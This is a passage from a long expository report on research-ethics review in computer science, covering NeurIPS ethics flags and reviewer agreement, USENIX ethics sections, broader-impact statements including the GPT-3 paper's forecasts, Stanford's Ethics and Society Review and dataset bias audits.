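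| 2022, as NeurIPS counted a year later | 362 in the main track and 112 in datasets, 474 of 10,858 (4.4%) | Flags only |
| 2023, NeurIPS | 395 in the main track and 107 in datasets, 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | Flags only |

Neither report explains why the two totals for 2022 differ. The figure for the datasets track rose from 81 to 112 in the later count, so removing mistaken flags would not by itself explain the difference. The later report calls its statistics preliminary. The discrepancy is small for the conference as a whole, but it makes any trend in the datasets track uncertain.

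In the four severe cases of 2022, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance and explained their reasons in writing. The chairs of the datasets track made the final decision.

The 2023 chairs took the fall in the overall flag rate as an encouraging sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That is possible, but the rate would also fall if reviewers flagged fewer papers by mistake or paid less attention to ethics. The form had also changed, and in 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, 80 flagged papers in the main track had no area marked, and for 38 the reviewer had chosen "I don't know".

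The change also makes it harder to interpret the report's most striking figure, a near tripling in the share of flagged papers with concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness. The number of these papers rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023, but the organizers appear to have divided the 2023 number by the 2022 total of 362 flagged papers. With the correct total of 395, the share rose from 13% to 31%, a factor of about 2.4. Some of that increase must come from reviewers who would previously have left the area blank.

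NAACL, the language-processing conference, flagged a larger share of its papers. It flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8%, and 13 papers in two smaller tracks (NAACL, 2021). The ethics chairs first removed flags that looked like mistakes, mostly ones with no written reason. Each of the remaining 113 papers went to two members of a 40-person committee from 22 countries, and nobody reviewed a paper from their own country. Of the 30 papers not already heading for rejection, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four.

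The program chairs, who made the final decisions, were more lenient. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances, one of which ended in rejection. Most of the conditions concerned ethics board approval or the rules of the websites from which authors had collected data.

### Would another committee flag the same papers?

In 2021, NeurIPS tested its review process by assigning each paper in a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, without telling either committee about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results for the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

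| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%. Flags are so rare that two committees flagging at random would agree nearly as often, because both would leave most papers unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

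By chance, about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882) would be on both lists and about 837.6 would be on neither, so the expected agreement is 838.2 out of 882, or 95.03%. The observed agreement was 95.58%. Kappa is therefore (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11, which is not far above chance level.

The two committees agreed more often than chance would predict. A paper flagged by the first committee had a 13% chance of being flagged by the second, compared with 2% for other papers. Two random lists of this length would share three or more papers only about one time in fifty. But because the overlap was only three papers, the estimate of kappa is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.3.

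The two committees were more consistent when accepting or rejecting papers. They disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Rare cases are harder to agree on, so a fairer comparison for the flags is the selection of papers for a talk or other special recognition, which was about as rare. Those selections were about as arbitrary as the flags. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers and again had only three in common, 8% better than chance.

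Whether a paper got an ethics review therefore depended largely on who reviewed it. With new reviewers, 20 of the 23 papers on the first list would not have had one. Individual reviewers also rarely agreed with each other. Only eight papers in the whole conference received a flag from more than one reviewer.

### Do ethics reviewers agree with each other?

Agreement was better once a paper reached the ethics reviewers. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews each. For 61% of them, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did see one. The reviewers therefore disagreed on about 26% of the 202 papers. Neither saw an issue in about 35%, and both saw one in the remaining 39%.

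If the reviewers had given each answer equally often but independently of each other, they would have split on about half the papers. A 26% rate of disagreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49, which is moderate agreement and much better than for the flags. This agreement may be somewhat inflated, because ethics reviewers discussed each paper together and could have influenced one another.

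The two reviewers agreed less on whether authors had dealt with the issue. In 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge it, and in 43% of those cases the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. The two therefore disagreed on about 35% of the papers, compared with about 46% expected by chance.

These figures suggest that the first step is the weaker one. An ethics reviewer has a specific paper, a stated concern and often relevant expertise, while a technical reviewer has to spot the problem unprompted while checking proofs and experiments. Bengio and colleagues had hoped that ethics reviewers could also rely on the passages authors pointed to in the checklist, but many had to read the whole paper in a short time. Their expertise was also uneven. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 offered expertise in discrimination and bias but only 13 in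 legal compliance, although reviewers had flagged nearly as many papers for legal concerns (28) as for bias (34).

### False flags and missed papers

In 2021, some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the authors had presented their results badly. Others flagged plagiarism because the organizers had listed it among the ethical issues on the form, although the program chairs should have handled those cases.

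NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. The organizers rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, so most of the gap must have another cause. Unwarranted ethics flags may explain part of it, since a technical reviewer irritated by a paper is probably more likely both to give it a low score and to flag it.

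The problem continued in 2022, when Luccioni and colleagues had to read 115 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged without choosing a category. They found no apparent issue in 103 of them. In the datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no ethical problem. Reviewers could choose categories but not add comments, so ethics reviewers had to guess why a paper had been flagged.

Organizers can count false flags, which waste time, but papers that nobody flags are harder to find. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn on ethical grounds, such as Tiny Images. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found papers that should have gone to ethics review. Bengio and colleagues recommended a systematic search at the start of the process, and the 2022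 chairs again used keywords to find papers that reviewers had missed.

Keyword searches apply the same test to every paper, so they avoid the arbitrariness of the flags. But they find only problems that are already on a list and that can be recognized from a word in the text. A search for "Tiny Images" will catch a paper that names that dataset, but not a skew in a company's private photographs, which the authors may describe in a single sentence.

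### What ethics reviewers raise and request

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 67 reviews (70%), reviewers raised matters of judgment, such as discrimination, surveillance, environmental cost or the use of questionable datasets. In 21 (22%), they pointed to a breach of the conference's policies, such as missing information about ethics-board approval or no discussion of negative effects.

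Several of the comments on bias were more specific than what authors typically write. One ethics reviewer noted that a paper's datasets were unbalanced by gender and age, so the model might work worse for some groups. Another reviewer, commenting on a method for reconstructing three-dimensional objects, asked for its performance on different people in a set of faces, instead of on the whole set or a few unrepresentative examples. The authors could do this without predicting anything about society, since they already had the model and the faces.

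Mostly, however, ethics reviewers asked for additions, which they recommended in 64 reviews (67%), compared with removals in only six. In about half the reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in about a quarter (26 reviews) they recommended how to reduce the harm. The requests for removal were more concrete. One reviewer advised the authors to drop an experiment that predicted how attractive people were, and another asked the authors to replace the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset. They agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier published paper had.

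In 14 reviews, ethics reviewers described the issue as one for a whole subfield, not just the paper under review. Some concluded that the authors should still address it, and others that it would be unfair to hold it against them. One paper used JFT-300M and JFT-3B, huge image collections that Google does not release. The ethics reviewer called them "reasonably established datasets" and thought that one group of authors should not have to answer for their use. This is fair to the authors, but if every reviewer reasons this way, no review will ever lead to an examination of the data.

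The language-processing conferences have adopted a similar standard. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as one that increases the risk of harm beyond the field's current norms. The guidelines ask ethics reviewers to link each issue to a clause of the association's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could fix it. They also tell reviewers not to apply their own country's rules. For example, a reviewer should not object that annotators earned less than the British minimum wage, but may ask whether they earned a living wage where they worked. The guidelines criticize an imaginary review that says only that a system will lead to biased medical diagnoses, because it cites no clause and proposes no remedy.

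Requirements like these should make reviews more consistent. However, the requirements refer to current norms, and a practice that everyone follows can't fall outside those norms. If most papers in a field rely on datasets that nobody has checked for bias, an ethics reviewer has little basis for objecting to another paper that does the same.

Authors who replied to the reviews in Liu and colleagues' sample were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. But they replied to only 56 of the 96 reviews, and the sample is mostly accepted papers. Across the whole conference, Bengio and colleagues count replies to 140 of 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. Going by these two counts, authors answered only about a quarter of the reviews that stayed private. Many of those authors had probably seen low technical scores by then and given up on the paper.

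A promise in a reply is also weaker than a change in the research. Liu and colleagues report that the organizers verified changes before acceptance only for the eight conditionally accepted papers. Nishi and colleagues found that authors at ICLR changed their wording more often than their methods.

### A compulsory ethics section in computer security

Computer security has gone further than machine learning in enforcing its ethics rules. Its leading conferences became stricter partly because of a 2021 scandal over University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent. From 2022, some of them set up ethics committees. Much as at NeurIPS, technical reviewers flag papers, committee members question the authors, and program chairs decide.

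USENIX Security also required an ethics section in every paper for its 2025 edition. It gave authors one extra page to fit both this section and another on sharing code and data (USENIX, 2025). Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in its first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section.

That figure is not a count of unethical research. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the program chairs as saying they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The rules covered more than ethics, and the chairs' totals are not broken down by rule. The two sources imply that the rate of such rejections fell from over 20% in the first cycle to about 9% or less in the second, evidently because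 authors quickly learned that they had to include the section.

It is less clear whether they also thought harder about ethics. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, ten of them senior, and more than half said that writing ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. Supporters of the rule also argued that the most troubling papers tend to come from authors who don't realize that ethics applies to them, and who would therefore skip an optional section.

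Other interviewees treated the section as a formality. Two junior researchers described copying from other papers or having a language model write it. A senior researcher compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which lead people to reuse the same password everywhere. One program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the automatic rejections. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics, so perfunctory sections could be more common than these accounts suggest.

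Hantke and colleagues still favor a compulsory ethics section. They would exempt authors who first answer a few set questions about whom the work affects, how it affects them, and what the authors have done about it. They also recommend that the security conferences agree on shared rules. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one leading conference and accepted at another.

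### Education or enforcement?

The NeurIPS organizers described their aim in 2021 as "educational, not prohibitive", so they sent even papers with no chance of acceptance to ethics reviewers, whose advice the authors could use in the next version. NAACL did the same for the same reason. The 2022 chairs also warned against penalizing authors, because laws and ethical standards differ between countries and many researchers have no ethics board to consult. That year some participants were still asking whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. The 2026 rules allow such rejections, at least in extreme cases.

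Most security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues considered the power to reject papers essential. One former program chair said that "if no one is ever rejected for unethical behavior", people inclined to misbehave have no incentive to stop. Advice alone works best on authors who already want to do better. Most interviewees thought that even important results should not excuse unethical methods, although one junior researcher argued for publishing a serious discovery anyway so that others could work on a defense.

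Rejecting a paper cannot prevent harm the research has already done, such as mistreating participants. NAACL's program chairs therefore wanted institutional review boards and university lawyers to do most of the ethics review at the start of a project. They also felt that a conference committee lacked the time and expertise. Their proposal suits questions of consent and website terms, but it would do little about later effects on society, which American boards are not supposed to count among a study's risks, or about dataset bias in research without human subjects.

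The consistency data are the best argument against strong penalties based on reviewers' judgment. If the organizers had rejected every flagged paper in the 2021 experiment, the two committees would have rejected 42 papers between them and agreed on three. Even if ethics reviewers had made the decision, the outcome for about a quarter of the papers would have depended on which of the two reviewers the organizers believed. Strict enforcement is easier to defend when everyone can apply the same test, such as whether a paper uses a withdrawn dataset or lacks a required section, than when reviewers must judge whether authors have thought seriously enough about bias.

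### Can software do the screening?

Automated screening could make review depend less on chance, because a program can check all 9,000 papers against the same questions. NeurIPS used a simple version, keyword searches. A language model could also identify, for example, a face-recognition method in a paper that never uses that term. But it would make mistakes too. A tool that misread reassurances as concerns, as the small models tested by Karamolegkou and colleagues did, would add to the false flags.

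For 2026, NeurIPS planned a trial that would let every reviewer use a conference-provided language model for some papers but not others. The trial covers reviewing in general, not ethics in particular. NeurIPS warned participants that authors might adjust their wording to please such a model, and authors could do this just as easily in an impact statement.

One of the security researchers proposed a simpler check: sending a random sample of unflagged papers to the ethics committee to see how many problematic papers reviewers fail to flag. Suppose ethics reviewers had read 200 of the 8,857 unflagged main-track papers at NeurIPS 2021 and found a real problem in ten. That would suggest about 440 such papers among all the unflagged ones, more than the 265 that reviewers flagged.

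## Can anyone judge the long-term effects of a research paper?

Ethics reviewers with more time and training would find more of the problems already visible in a paper, such as an unbalanced dataset. They would still struggle to say what the paper might lead to in ten years. Authors have the same difficulty when they write impact statements, though how much depends on the kind of effect they are describing.

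### Intended use, misuse and wide adoption

Researchers at the company that trained an image generator on a billion of its own photographs can test how it behaves when people use it as intended. If they suspect that it draws nearly every doctor as a man, they can generate a thousand pictures of doctors and count the men. Anticipating failure and misuse takes more imagination, because the researchers have to think of someone who would want a fake photograph of a neighbor, but they can then test whether the generator will produce one. The effects of wide adoption are much harder to study. If millions of people use such generators for years, photographers may lose work and courts may stop trusting photographs as evidence, but no experiment on the generator can settle whether that will happen.

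The NeurIPS checklist covers harm from intended use, wrong results and misuse, but has no separate question about gradual changes that follow from wide adoption. In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider "foreseeable situations" in which a technology's direct application, side effects or misuse could physically harm people. The word "foreseeable" limits authors' responsibility to what they could reasonably have known.

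The effects of a research paper's wide adoption are hard to foresee, partly because general methods have so many uses. A faster way to train neural networks, for example, helps both people who detect tumors and people who track dissidents. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that forecasting such effects is hard even for social scientists and ethicists who specialize in it.

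It is also hard to say how much any one paper contributes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, lists a series of earlier models that grew from 213 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to 17 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion. If one of the teams building these models had stopped, another would probably have taken the same step a little later, so a single paper may only bring a result forward by some months.

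A paper's long-term effects depend on choices that nobody has made yet, such as what a company will charge for a model or what a legislature will ban. An impact statement can influence those choices, and if its warning leads people to prevent a harm, the warning will later look mistaken.

ICML's 2026 rules allow for these difficulties by making authors responsible mainly for risks directly tied to their work. Dangers that would arise only if people applied a general-purpose method in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may be beyond what a paper can reasonably cover. Authors need not discuss them "comprehensively", which suggests that a brief mention may still be appropriate. ICML does not define "speculative", so authors largely decide for themselves which risks qualify. Even a general-purpose method can have an obvious misuse, such as using a language model to write fraudulent emails.

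### Benefits and risks of asking

Prunkl and colleagues compared the 2020 NeurIPS requirement with similar rules elsewhere and described four possible benefits of impact statements. Researchers know the limits of their methods better than regulators do, so they may notice a danger early and give lawmakers more time. Other people can then act on the warning, for instance by working on a defense. Researchers who have to reflect on their work may choose different projects later. And a large collection of statements could show where the field agrees about a risk and where it doesn't, even if many individual forecasts are wrong.

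They also listed six risks:

- Statements may be uninformative, biased or too speculative.
- Ethics may come to seem trivial, as if a paragraph could settle questions that specialists study for years.
- Researchers may resent the task and turn against responsible research in general.
- Readers may feel falsely reassured when authors omit or understate a risk.
- The rule may give the impression that individual authors are the best judges of their work's effects, or that ethics is something to add at the end.
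- The research community may polarize along political or institutional lines.

Other researchers later documented disclaimers and copied ethics sections, which bear out the worries about quality and resentment. The worry about polarization has some support too. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) write in *Atomist or Holist?* that the debate over impact statements had at times descended into name-calling and threats of "cancellation".

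### Objections and replies

Researchers often predict the social benefits of their work, though some object that forecasts about society are guesswork and do not belong in a scientific paper. Predicting better cancer diagnosis in an introduction takes the same kind of reasoning as warning that insurers could use the diagnoses to refuse coverage. Researchers can also make a warning conditional and explain the mechanism. For example, they could write that fraud will require fewer people once a model's messages are reliable enough to send unchecked. Readers can assess that reasoning without knowing when, or whether, the condition will be met.

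A more practical complaint is that the statement burdens authors. Prunkl and colleagues expect researchers with a deadline to put their time into the experiments, especially if the statement hardly affects acceptance. In 2020 most authors spent less than two hours on the statement, which may be enough time to think of the obvious misuses but not to study any of them.

The objection that researchers lack the expertise to judge long-term effects is harder to answer. Prunkl and colleagues compare asking them to do so with asking an ethicist whether a computationally feasible method exists for implementing fairness. They also describe a British experiment by Owen and Goldberg, in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote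 about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This suggests that authors need help from such specialists more than an exemption from assessing the effects of their work.

Some critics doubt that anyone has the relevant expertise. Greene and colleagues call them atomists because they want to keep facts separate from values. Atomists point out that experts in most sciences converge on answers while moral philosophers keep disagreeing, so a conference has no neutral authority to defer to. They also hold that scientists don't control what others do with their findings, a view some authors expressed in their impact statements. Their opponents, the holists, reply that values already shape what researchers study and that people who understand a technology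 have a duty to warn those who don't.

This dispute matters more for deciding what to do about a harm than for finding it. Whether a diagnostic program misses more cancers in one group of patients is a factual question. The atomists' objection is stronger when a conference decides whether to refuse to publish the program, because that decision depends partly on values.

Even on factual questions, academic specialists can miss what affected people would notice. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, describe a program in Togo that used machine learning on mobile phone records to decide who would receive emergency cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy experts worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the records, while villagers worried about what their spouses, households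 or neighbors might learn. The researchers nearly missed this because they had first asked villagers to imagine possible uses of phone data, and many responded with blank stares. The villagers had plenty to say once the researchers explained the data with pictures and stories and asked how they would feel if a spouse or the village saw it.

Authors also have an incentive to play harms down. Prunkl and colleagues expect the pressure to be strongest in companies, which have products to protect and lawsuits to avoid. They suggest prizes for good statements, encouragement to cite them, and ways to reduce the legal and reputational risks of being candid. These measures might help a willing author, but they would do little to stop an employer who wants a sentence removed. Independent readers are probably a better remedy, if they can see enough of the work to notice what is missing.

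### What the GPT-3 paper foresaw

The GPT-3 paper is a good test because it discussed social effects at length in 2020, and much has happened since. It concentrated on misuse and bias, with a short passage on energy.

OpenAI's researchers named six possible misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting (inventing a situation to get information out of a victim). To judge how close these dangers were, they monitored online forums where people discussed fraud and malware. They found a burst of discussion after the release of GPT-2 in 2019 but no successful use since. They also consulted analysts who track well-funded groups such as government hackers and who had seen no change in those groups' operations.

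The researchers concluded that misuse by people with low or moderate skills was not an immediate threat, but that more reliable models could change this. They reasoned that if a propaganda program produced nonsense 1% of the time, a person would still have to check everything it wrote. They expected AI researchers to "eventually" build models consistent enough to increase malicious users' interest.

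Much of this proved right. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, schools and universities soon had to deal with essays that students had not written. Criminals now use language models for phishing and fraud. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI reported closing the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organizations, with people intervening at only a few points. The need for constant human checking had limited misuse in 2020, but by late 2026 that need had largely gone because AI agents could complete long tasks with little supervision.

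The forecast had no date, however, so a reader in 2020 could not have known whether to prepare for 2022 or 2040. The list of misuses also left out code for cyberattacks, although the same section mentioned code completion as a benefit. A year and a half later, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) included such code, along with surveillance and censorship. It also cited a workshop's conclusion that working out all the possible uses and misuses of these models is difficult.

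OpenAI's researchers mostly measured bias instead of forecasting it. They gave GPT-3 phrases such as "The detective was a" and found that, for 83% of 388 occupations, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. When they added "competent" before the occupation, the average skew toward men nearly doubled on their logarithmic scale. They could test all this directly on the model, and anyone with access to its word probabilities could repeat the test.

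The energy passage illustrates how a correct measurement can be of little use in predicting the effects of wide adoption. Generating 100 pages with GPT-3 took around 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which the researchers described as surprisingly efficient. If a billion people each generated one page a day at that rate, they would use 4 million kilowatt-hours a day, a constant draw of about 167 megawatts, or roughly the output of a small power station. In 2020, researchers could measure the energy used per page but could not know how many pages people would generate, so they could not calculate the total.

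The paper's section on social effects leaves out some of the largest controversies. Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI for using their work as training data. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The section also doesn't discuss job losses or the danger that honest users would believe what a model made up. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The paper had warned about deliberate abuse of legal processes, but the lawyer who used ChatGPT believed the cases were real.

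The researchers said they were covering only two main issues, so not all of these gaps are failures of foresight. It is also debatable which of the missing harms were unforeseeable. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw people confide in ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a therapist, but emotional attachment to chatbots may still have seemed speculative in 2020. Under ICML's current rule, authors who had never heard of ELIZA could sincerely classify the risk as speculative.

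### How often are such forecasts right?

The GPT-3 case proves that researchers can name important misuses years in advance and identify a condition that would make them more likely, but it is weak evidence of how often authors succeed. OpenAI's researchers had the model, the means to monitor forums and access to professional analysts, and they wrote the longest statement of the year. The paper is famous because the technology became important, so it is also far from a random choice among the 1,898 papers of NeurIPS 2020.

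No one appears to have systematically compared old impact statements with later events. The closest work, *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), starts from the events. It sorts cases from a public database of AI incidents and matches them to the principles in ethics guidelines. Service robots, language and vision models, and self-driving vehicles had the most incidents. Guideline writers can use the study to check whether their categories cover what went wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone had foreseen it.

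Researchers could run a proper test with the 2020 statements, although it would need careful scoring. Vague warnings would have to count for little, since bias or loss of privacy will almost certainly happen somewhere. Researchers could check whether authors' specific warnings came true more often than a standard list of harms attached to papers at random. They would also need to look for cases where a warning had prevented the harm, so as not to count those warnings as mistakes.

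### Methods for imagining harms

Without such a test, designers of tools for anticipating harm can show that the tools help people think of more possible harms, but not that they help people find the right ones. The simplest tools are lists of questions. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends the Heilmeier Catechism, in which researchers state their aims without jargon and say who would care if they succeeded, what the risks are and how they would check for success. It also suggests two card decks that a team can work through together, the Tarot Cards of Tech and IDEO's AI Ethics Cards.

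Such prompts may be too general to help people picture a harm they have never seen. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) therefore describes a classroom exercise based on real incidents. A student who has read about a particular failure may recognize the same danger in a new project.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes several programs that supply examples automatically. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures might harm different groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles. While a developer writes instructions for a language model, Farsight compares numerical representations of the text to find incident reports, usually on similar subjects, and suggests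 use cases and harms that the developer can edit. RiskLens itself ranks past incidents by relevance to a product, based on the product's technical features, operation and users.

These programs are likely to be most useful for misuse and failure, where there is often a precedent. They are less useful for changes that have never happened before. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a language-model assistant for research ethics in the social sciences and lists its performance on new issues missing from its training data as an open question. The paper describes the assistant as a supplement to an ethics committee, not a substitute for one.

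*Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) advises authors to list possible harms before they think about remedies, because otherwise they tend to focus on problems they know how to fix. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2025) describes an assessment template that researchers at Microsoft designed with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. They then tried it on 15 research interns and found both strengths and limitations. Any template can be filled in mechanically, and Barnett and colleagues worried that researchers would treat even their own list of harms from AI music as boxes to tick.

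### Assessing a paper's bearing on catastrophic risk

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed asking how a paper changes the process that leads to more advanced AI, rather than asking its authors to predict events. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

In their questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors which hazards or failures their work would reduce, and whether the method depends on people being reliable. They also ask whether the method makes a system less useful, since competing companies might then abandon the method. Authors must also describe one way their work could speed up progress in general capabilities, the broad abilities that make a system better at most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety more than they improve those capabilities.

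Under the NeurIPS rules, a paper on a generic optimization method need not mention that the method would help people train deepfake models faster. On this questionnaire, that general speedup would be one of the main things to report. The approach suits a field in which each paper contributes a little to a shared outcome, and authors can test some of their answers. For example, if a model with a new safety method also does better on unrelated reasoning tests, the apparent safety gain may come from a more capable model.

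The rest is much harder to check. To decide whether a small speedup matters, authors must judge how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen, and experts disagree greatly on both. Authors who believe in their method will also tend to judge its balance favorably. The questionnaire is probably most useful for getting authors to state their assumptions so that others can dispute them.

### Review before the work starts

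All the conference rules have the drawback that review comes after the research is finished. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) comes earlier. Researchers who win a grant from a participating program don't receive the money until they have completed the review. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Michael Bernstein, one of the founders, traces the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz. IRBs leave out long-range effects, and Satz had observed that they focus on risks to human subjects rather than to human society.

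Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works. Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal, describing risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The funding program first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel from fields such as medicine, history and computer science then read each selected proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond. It can recommend against funding, but the program makes the final decision.

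The founders added the requirement for principles and design decisions after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. The requirement is a practical response to the incentive to play down harms, because applicants must say what they will do about a risk even if they consider it remote.

One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, which students the data would represent, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers then agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity.

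In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. A second reader with different training evidently notices risks that authors miss, although these counts don't measure how serious the risks were.

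Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All said they would submit to the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change. Another six were at too early a stage to do so but expected some influence. One of the four had reorganized a project on buildings to center on privacy. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that some researchers had applied partly because of the ethics review.

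Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, told the US National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic and realized, from an example in the instructions, that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the ESR for more help, so the ESR developed a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

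These later figures record what reviewers and researchers discussed, so they do not show whether the funded projects did less harm than they otherwise would have, which is what a funder would most like to know.

| | Review before funding (Stanford) | Review at publication (NeurIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Proposals that a participating program wants to fund | Mainly papers that someone flags, whoever paid for the research |
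| What reviewers can examine | A plan | Finished methods and results, and a description of the data |
| What researchers can still change | The question, partners, data and tests | Mostly the text, some experiments, and what they release |
| Leverage | Delay or loss of the grant | Conditions on publication or, rarely, rejection |
| Evidence of consistency | No study yet of whether different panelists raise the same concerns | Weak agreement on flags, moderate agreement among ethics reviewers |

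Review before funding has a better chance of changing a project, but not if the researchers have already made the important choices. One interviewee at Stanford said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already completed. Reviewers also have to judge a plan that may change. Bernstein and colleagues hoped to ask for updates in the annual grant reports, but the research may not be widely adopted until long after the last report.

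Some engineers at Stanford feared that a panel with the power to reject proposals would block important questions over harms that might never happen. This is a good reason to use that power rarely when the harm is distant and uncertain, but a weaker reason not to ask for a specific test or a more representative dataset. Such a request burdens researchers less than losing the project would, and the added work can be useful whether or not the harm occurs.

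A company that pays for its own research does not apply for a university grant, so the researchers behind the image generator might meet outside reviewers only when they submit a paper. By then the dataset of a billion photographs already exists. A reviewer cannot know how the generator will affect photographers' incomes in ten years, but can reasonably ask who appears in the photographs and how the company checked.

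## What does a bias audit of a large open dataset find?

The company could answer that question with a dataset audit, a systematic inspection for bias and harmful content. Outsiders can't audit its private photographs, but researchers have audited similar public collections. One is LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Its makers gathered them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers have used the set to train models that link images and text.

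### What an audit can measure

Researchers can measure representation (how often each group appears in a dataset) and association (what each group appears with) from the data alone. If they also have a model trained on the data, they can test for transfer, which is whether the model reproduces any skew in the data.

Associations can involve animals and objects as well as people. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, report that about 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. A collection can be skewed in this way even if every photograph is genuine and correctly labeled, and a model trained on it may fail to recognize a turtle that isn't on a beach. Choi and Lim wrote software that finds such skews automatically. It separates the features that identify the animal, such as its shell, from the surroundings.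 It counts an element of the surroundings as a bias if its prominence in pictures of that animal is at least one standard deviation above the average for all such elements. This cutoff is a convention, and a stricter one would yield fewer biases.

### Labeling 200 million people

LAION-400M has no labels for gender or ethnicity, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had to create them before they could count people by group. LAION distributes web addresses instead of images, and some of the images disappear over time. The researchers used a copy from September 2022 with about 376 million image-text pairs.

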